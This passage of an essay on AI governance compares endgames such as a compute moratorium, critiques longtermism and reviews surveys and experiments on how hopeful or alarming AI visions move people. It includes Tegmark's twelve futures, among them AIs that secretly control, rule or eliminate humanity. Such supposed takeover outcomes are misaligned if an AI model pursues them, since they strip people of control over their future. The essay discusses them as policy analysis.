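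The described situation, or endgame, must provide existential security from AI, at least long enough for people to plan their future carefully, and it must keep many futures open. The strategy for reaching the endgame must be plausible, which rules out persuading every company to stop voluntarily tomorrow. It must also give people something to do, unlike hoping for an unexpected technical barrier. A good theory should also work under different assumptions about how fast AI advances and how hard it is to control.

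Convergence Analysis suggests that a secure endgame should be expected to last several hundred or several thousand years before it fails. If the expected time to failure is 500 years and the risk is constant, the chance of failure in the first century is about 18 per cent, slightly more than Ord's 1 in 6 estimate of existential risk from all causes this century. If the expected time is 5,000 years, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

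Nuclear history shows why the endgame matters. After 1945, Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the atomic bomb to force other countries to disarm or join an American alliance, even if this took one or two wars. The world came to rely on deterrence instead, which Convergence Analysis doesn't count as existential security because it works only while leaders act rationally. Amodei's coalition would also use a temporary lead to set the terms for everyone else, though he relies much more than Russell did on sharing the benefits.

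Convergence Analysis considers three candidate endgames: an indefinite moratorium on the most powerful AI, a single well-controlled AI system or agency that enforces safety, and d/acc. The moratorium is the closest to what campaigners want. Under it, nobody trains AI above an agreed threshold, an international body controls the chips needed to exceed it, and people use weaker systems while they decide whether to ever go further.

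A moratorium does well on keeping options open, because people could lift it once they had good safeguards. Its security is more doubtful, because algorithms improve and developers need fewer chips each year to reach the same capability. If a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips today and that number falls by two-thirds each year, the run will need about two chips after ten years. A reader of the proposal concluded that a permanent moratorium would have to control personal computers as well as data centres, but thought that controlling data centres might be enough for 10 or 20 years. If the ban slowed research so that the number fell by only a third each year, the run would still need about 1,700 chips after ten years, which inspectors could find more easily.

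A moratorium on data centres alone therefore only gains time. Thinking about the end state shows that its supporters also need to say what people should do before it stops working, which "pause AI" leaves out. People might use the time to solve alignment, or to build defences against whatever others eventually train on small machines.

The endgame people want can also help them judge policies. Outside evaluators and chip tracking would help enforce either a moratorium or the milder slowdown that Amodei wants. A larger American lead would help a moratorium much less and might harm it, since China would have to agree to stop while it was behind. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare policies this way across nine visions. They find that better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable in almost all of them, while increasing the US lead over China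 looks less valuable in visions that depend on a balance of power. People who disagree about the endgame can still work together on policies that suit almost every vision, such as better cybersecurity.

An endgame of this kind is much less than a good future. Convergence Analysis says that such an endgame doesn't describe human flourishing and only keeps it possible. This makes it easier for rivals to agree on, but a company and a campaigner could support the same endgame and still want very different worlds afterwards.

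### Whose future it is

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), the philosopher Carla Zoe Cremer and the risk researcher Luke Kemp object to how a vision of the good future enters the study of existential risk. They call the field's most influential framework the "techno-utopian approach". It combines the hope that technology will transform humanity with a moral theory that gives enormous weight to future populations. People who use it tend to follow Bostrom in counting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

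Because of that choice, the framework could count a society's decision to live well without ever settling space or building superintelligence as a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war. Extreme measures such as worldwide surveillance might then seem justified to protect a future that most people never chose. Cremer and Kemp add that the people who hold this vision are few and unrepresentative. They want researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which societies are good, and they want the public to have a say in what to do about the risks.

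Émile Torres argues in *Against Longtermism* (2021) that when the imagined future includes vast numbers of digital people spread across the galaxies, the suffering of anyone alive today counts for almost nothing by comparison. A believer might then accept terrible harm now for a slightly better chance of reaching that future. Alice Crary, a philosopher, argues in *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023) that such thinking draws attention away from the economic and political arrangements that are hurting people now, and that this suits rich donors who have benefited from them. Her criticism can hold even if everyone involved is sincere, because donors can fund the visions they find appealing and leave the others without staff or publicity.

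Torres's objection has little force against Amodei, who promises cures, income and political freedom mostly to people already alive. It is much stronger against arguments that depend on billions of galaxies. But Cremer and Kemp's point about consent applies to the entente strategy, in which democracies would set the terms for everyone else. Amodei admits that his vision contains political choices that not everyone will share. He also thinks that many different attempts to imagine a good world lead to roughly the same place, because people everywhere can agree that children should not die of preventable diseases. But people can agree on that and still disagree about which governments should have the most powerful weapons.

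Defenders of the field can reply that nobody can study existential risk without any values. Even someone who studies only extinction must decide how much freedom or wealth people should give up to make it less likely. This is correct, but it is also a reason to ask more people. The Future of Life Institute's condition that the public must strongly support superintelligence before anyone builds it partly addresses this, but doesn't specify which public counts or how to measure support.

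Companies have a more obvious interest in the future they describe. Promising abundance helps them attract investors and staff, and warnings can help too, because they imply that the product is very powerful. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement". Saanya Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, points out that Anthropic benefits if people see advanced AI as too dangerous for small start-ups to build, although she believes Amodei is sincere. Alberto notes that some readers dismissed the September essay as marketing ahead of the company's public share sale.

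Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Any workable slowdown has to protect the companies that join it, because no company would sign an agreement that would ruin it. A critic could read the quoted phrase as describing an agreement among the leading companies to stay in the lead. But Amodei's motives don't settle whether a slowdown is a good idea, and employees of competing companies have asked for the means to carry one out.

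A better test is what a company accepts when its interests and its promises conflict. Letting outside evaluators publish embarrassing findings would be some evidence of good faith, and supporting a law that let competitors catch up would be stronger evidence. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but that is the company's own account. Outsiders can check a promise about evaluators within months, but they will have to wait until the 2030s to check a promise to cure most diseases, and by then the decisions it helped justify may be irreversible.

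## What people want from the future and how hopeful pictures affect them

Companies and campaigners promise futures they assume people want. Some of them, including Amodei, also expect a hopeful picture of the future to motivate people. Researchers can test both ideas by asking people which futures they prefer and by measuring what happens after people imagine or read about a good one.

### Twelve futures to choose from

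Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, described twelve possible futures in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* and invited the public to choose among them. The table groups them by what happens to people, using the short descriptions that Conn (2017) wrote for the institute's website in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. "Uploads" are human minds running on computers.

| What happens to people | Futures |
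|---|---|
| They live alongside new kinds of mind | *Libertarian utopia*: property rights keep the peace between humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences. *Egalitarian utopia*: humans, cyborgs and uploads have a guaranteed income and no private property |
| An AI controls their world | *Benevolent dictator*: most people welcome its strict rules. *Protector god*: it hides and lets people feel in control. *Zookeeper*: it keeps some people, who lament their fate |
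| An AI has a restricted role | *Gatekeeper*: it interferes only to stop anyone building another superintelligence. *Enslaved god*: people confine it and use what it makes, for good or ill |
| They stop the technology themselves | *1984*: a surveillance state bans some AI research. *Reversion*: society returns to a life like that of the Amish |
| They die out | *Conquerors*: AI gets rid of them. *Descendants*: AI replaces them gracefully. *Self-destruction*: they drive themselves extinct before anyone builds superintelligence |

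Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) reports the answers of the first 14,866 people to respond. The questions included whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) states that over 50,000 people took the survey in 2017.

Anyone who visited the website could answer, so the results describe people who follow the institute or had heard of the book. A large number of answers doesn't fix this. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, a 2019 report on American opinion by a research group on AI policy, finds more support for developing AI among people with programming experience. It also cites a 2017 European survey in which 67 per cent of men and 54 per cent of women viewed AI positively. If four-fifths of the respondents had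 been men instead of half, overall approval would have risen from 60.5 to 64.4 per cent. Interest in the subject probably distorts the answers more than gender does, but the direction is hard to determine, because some people seek out a survey on superintelligence out of excitement and others out of fear.

Preferences among the twelve futures would be hard to interpret even with a representative sample, because each future combines several features. The libertarian utopia differs from the egalitarian one in having both private property and superintelligences, so a preference for either could be about economics or about AI. Some of the descriptions are also loaded. It is hard to choose a future whose inhabitants lament their fate, and easier to accept a dictator whom most people welcome. Tegmark's separate questions about control, consciousness and space avoid most of these problems.

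### What national surveys ask

More recent surveys use national samples, but their questions are mostly about what governments should do, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what kind of future people want. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. About three-quarters wanted strong regulation, like that of medicines. As Fortune (2025) reported, only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development of advanced AI, and 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable.

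That 64 per cent combines two groups who want different things. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while 34 per cent would allow it once developers had shown that it was safe and controllable. Both groups would support a ban today, but the first group, nearly half of the total, would want it to continue even if engineers solved the safety problem. Tegmark's list includes very little that would appeal to this group. Going by the short descriptions, the only futures without superintelligence are the egalitarian utopia, the surveillance state, the return to a simpler life and self-destruction. The list does not include a future of useful but limited tools, like the one Foresight describes.

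The institute released the poll alongside its own call for a ban, and Transformer discloses that the institute funds its publisher. Asking whether something should be "provably safe" first also invites agreement. But other pollsters have found similar views. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier surveys of the American public and finds that concern consistently outweighs excitement, that concern has probably grown, and that most people favour regulation. People are more optimistic about particular uses, including some in medicine.

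Swedes gave more hopeful answers to a different question, about what they expect from AI. In the survey *When Will AI Transform Society* (2025), most respondents expected major medical breakthroughs. The researchers sorted respondents into groups with similar answers. The largest group, nearly half of the sample, was mainly optimistic and only modestly worried. The second largest also expected medical advances but feared mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence.

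The Swedish and American results needn't conflict, because a person can expect AI to cure diseases and still want strict rules for the companies that build it. Expecting something is also different from wanting it. Most Swedish respondents thought AI would never do every type of job as well as humans, though 12 per cent expected it to within ten years, and the researchers suspect their wording encouraged scepticism. People who don't believe such AI is possible have had little reason to consider what sort of world they would want it to create.

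These surveys suggest that many people hope for better medicine and that most Americans want somebody to check that powerful AI is safe before companies build it. They don't show how people would divide up space, whether they would give digital minds a vote, or whether they would prefer a varied future to a uniformly happy one. Philosophical accounts of a good future differ on these questions, which few respondents will have thought about before.

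### Imagining an ideal society

Foresight's theory is that picturing a good future helps to bring it about. The most direct test of this comes from psychologists who asked ordinary people to describe their own utopias. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando et al., 2018) starts from the sociologist Ruth Levitas's argument that utopias can give people a goal to work towards, make them more critical of their present society, or offer them a pleasant escape from it.

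In the first of three studies, 341 people in the United States and Britain spent about five minutes describing an ideal society and then answered a questionnaire. Those who valued utopian thinking more were more eager to change their society. But they also found daydreaming and escape more appealing, as one would expect if some people have more active imaginations.

The second study was an experiment with 201 Americans. Some described their utopia first, and others went straight to the questionnaire. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to do each of five activities, including talking to friends about the need for change, giving money and volunteering. Those who had described a utopia averaged 4.76, against 4.34 for the others. This gap is 0.34 standard deviations, which means that, if scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the utopia groups was keener to act than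 about 63 per cent of the comparison group.

Describing a utopia also made people less satisfied with their society, by 0.45 standard deviations, and less inclined to think its institutions were fair, by 0.50. It had almost no effect on the appeal of escape. A hopeful picture can therefore produce discontent. That may be what a campaigner wants, but it is less useful to a company that describes a wonderful future to win support for its present plans.

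The comparison group had written nothing, so the act of writing might have caused some of the effect. The third study therefore had 197 people write about one of five subjects: an ordinary day, their current society, an ideal society, the ideal followed by the current one, or the current one followed by the ideal. People who described only the ideal society, or the ideal and then the current one, were again more willing to act and more critical than those who described an ordinary day or only their current society. People who described the current society first and the ideal second answered no differently from those who had not imagined a utopia.

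This replicates the main result, though by the same team in the same paper. When Fernando and colleagues pooled all three studies, the effect on willingness to act rose to 0.66 standard deviations, but that figure mixes the experiments with the first study's correlations. The second study's 0.34 is a better estimate of the effect of asking someone to imagine a utopia. All the results concern intentions people reported within minutes, and nobody checked whether they later volunteered or gave money.

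### When a pleasant fantasy replaces effort

Research on personal goals suggests the opposite. In four experiments published in 2011, the psychologists Heather Kappes and Gabriele Oettingen found that positive fantasies about an idealised future left people with less energy to pursue it than negative, neutral or more questioning ones did. Fernando and colleagues cite related studies in which such fantasies also made people less likely to reach their goals. The proposed explanation is that people who imagine having succeeded enjoy some of the reward in advance and so feel less need to work for it.

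Oettingen's remedy, called mental contrasting, is to imagine the wish fulfilled first and then the present reality that stands in its way. Someone who wants better grades would picture getting them and then think about the evenings they waste. The order matters because the wish becomes a standard against which the present looks inadequate. In her research, thinking only about the wish or only about the present does not make people more committed to the goal.

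Fernando's third study fits half of this account. Order mattered for utopias too, but people who imagined only the ideal were just as willing to act as those who then compared it with reality. The team suggests that people who imagine an ideal society compare it with their own without being told to. This is plausible, since most people's utopias probably consist of fixes for what they think is wrong with the world. But with only about 40 people in each of its five groups, the study would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting a further gain of 0.34 standard deviations from contrasting.

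Another reason for the disagreement may be that the two lines of research measure different things. Kappes and Oettingen measured energy and achievement, while Fernando's team asked people what they wanted to do. Someone could describe a utopia, sincerely intend to volunteer, and then do nothing because the fantasy had already cheered them up. In that case both results would be correct, and hopeful pictures would do more to encourage good intentions than to bring about change.

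Writers of hopeful scenarios have good reason to include obstacles, at least until someone follows participants for longer. Backcasting already follows the order that worked, since the writer describes the good future first and then what prevents it. The workshop scenarios that named no obstacles are closer to the fantasies Oettingen warns about.

### Which parts of a future move people

The content of an imagined future may also affect what people do. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies with 595 people in total. Participants imagined society in 2050 after some change, such as action to limit climate change, looser abortion laws, legal marijuana or a shift in the power of different religious groups. They then rated how that society would differ from today's in its problems, such as crime and inequality; its development, such as education and technology;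 and people's character and values. The researchers compared these ratings with participants' current support for the change.

Expectations about benevolence were the only ones linked to support consistently and independently of the others. People who thought the change would lead to a warmer and more moral society were more likely to favour it. Expectations of better technology or less crime were not linked to support as reliably.

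If this applies to AI, it is a problem for most hopeful accounts of AI, which promise cures, income and scientific progress. A scenario in which people also treat one another better might win more support than one that adds ten years to life expectancy. But Bain's team measured opinions and did not assign people to different futures, so people's existing views could have shaped the futures they imagined. Someone who already supports legal marijuana, for example, has a reason to imagine pleasant people living under it. The studies were also small, averaging about 74 people each, so they could easily have missed weaker links with technology or crime. The strongest reason to believe the result is that it appeared across several unrelated subjects.

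*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a larger climate experiment with 1,654 participants, raises the same problem about cause and effect. It tested AI-written messages presented as coming from a person or a child in the future. Participants considered one future in which society acts together on climate change and another in which it fails to. The more positively people felt about the successful future, the more they supported climate policy (a coefficient of 0.62). People who felt less negative about the failed future tended to support climate policy less, but this link was much weaker (−0.22).

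The experiment varied the letters, not how people felt about the two futures, so it doesn't show that hope increases support for climate policy nearly three times as much as fear does. People who already support the policies will naturally like a future in which they succeed. Among people with similar feelings and expectations about both futures, those who had read the child's letter supported the policies slightly less than those who had not. A touching message may therefore irritate some readers while moving others.

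### Hopeful and alarming messages about AI

Theory alone does not establish whether hopeful or alarming messages should work better. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* describes dystopia as a utopian vision in disguise, because fear of the worst possible society can guide people's efforts just as a wish for the best one can. Only experiments can answer the question, and those on AI have mostly studied alarming messages.

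The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi come closest to comparing hopeful and alarming messages. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial. They mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias, and it probably doesn't. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the result, the alarming accounts made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about current harms. The finding covers only concern, so it leaves open whether hopeful headlines make people more willing to act.

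*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after a talk, discussion and questions at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The share who thought reducing this risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, a difference of only two or three people.

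The event most affected people who knew little about the subject. Among them, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised theirs and 20 per cent lowered it. This suggests that alarming arguments work best on people who haven't heard them before, though the experts may have had firmer opinions. The audience had chosen to attend, and no comparison group spent the evening on a hopeful book about AI. Such a group might also have become more worried, just from thinking about powerful machines for two hours.

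Alarming messages can reach a lot of people. In November 2017, the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film about cheap autonomous weapons, which had around 60 million views by the time of the institute's annual report. The institute also built a website explaining what concerned citizens could do, and over 200,000 people visited it in the last month and a half of the year. That is about one visitor for every 300 views, a rough ratio because some people watched more than once and others found the site by different routes. Still, even this very successful warning seems to have led only a small fraction of its audience to look for something to do.

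How people receive a message may matter as much as whether it is hopeful. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives under different government policies. They tested it in two experiments with preregistered hypotheses, one about science funding (1,007 people) and one about protecting satellites from hackers (894 people).

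| Topic | Compared with reading an expert's story | Compared with writing about something unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The numbers are effects on policy attitudes, measured in standard deviations. For satellites, the average person who wrote a personal story had stronger views than about 70 per cent of those who read the expert's version. For science funding, the effect was small, and it may be zero when compared with unrelated writing. Perhaps the effect was larger for satellites because most people have no settled opinion about satellite security, so a story can change their minds more easily. If so, stories about superintelligence might have a large effect now and a smaller one as the subject becomes familiar. The Harvard event similarly had the most effect on newcomers.

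This and the utopia experiments are some evidence for having people write about the future themselves. Foresight's online course does that, but most people who encounter a hopeful scenario are reading someone else's. Reading Petrini and Erkers's account of 2035 may not have the same effect as writing one's own.

A hopeful message about AI could also raise or lower support for regulation depending on who delivers it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examines how trust in companies and governments influences support for regulation, separately from perceived risk. A chief executive's essay about curing cancer might make readers keener to see a good future but also more inclined to trust the company, and so they might support less regulation. The same picture from a campaign group could lead them to support more. An experiment that ignored who was speaking would average these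 effects and might find no overall change.

### From willingness to decisions

The evidence gives campaigners some reason to ask people what society they would like and then discuss the obstacles to it. There is much less reason to believe that a ready-made description of a future society will inspire the public, and no reason to abandon warnings, which make people more concerned. Amodei's claim that people need something to fight for is reasonable, but the utopia experiments support it only for goals that people chose themselves.

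The participants' answers may not predict what governments and AI companies will do. Most participants were online volunteers who risked nothing by saying they would act. Officials have to consider voters, budgets and rival countries, and executives their investors and competitors. Both may already want the good future but think they can secure it only by moving first. Public support doesn't guarantee a policy change either. Most Americans wanted stronger regulation in 2025, but President Trump still rejected a slowdown a year later.

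A person can worry about extinction and bias at once, as Hoes and Gilardi found, but a regulator with 20 staff has to decide how many of them will work on each. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that their experiment leaves open how alarming accounts affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The same is true of hopeful accounts. A ministry whose vision of AI is mostly about medicine may recruit doctors and economists and have nobody who understands cybersecurity, even if every official there worries about hackers.

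Researchers could test some of this by sending hopeful briefings about AI to some local councils and alarming ones to others, then seeing which councils asked for more advice or put AI on their agenda. Local officials will answer questions about AI, as the 2022 and 2023 surveys used in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* show. A similar test isn't possible with the companies that build the most advanced models, because there are too few of them and too much else affects what they do.

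Amodei's change of mind is one of the few cases outsiders can examine. He went from recommending speed to recommending a slowdown while promising almost the same future. The hopeful picture may have given him a reason to care about the outcome, but it was compatible with both recommendations.
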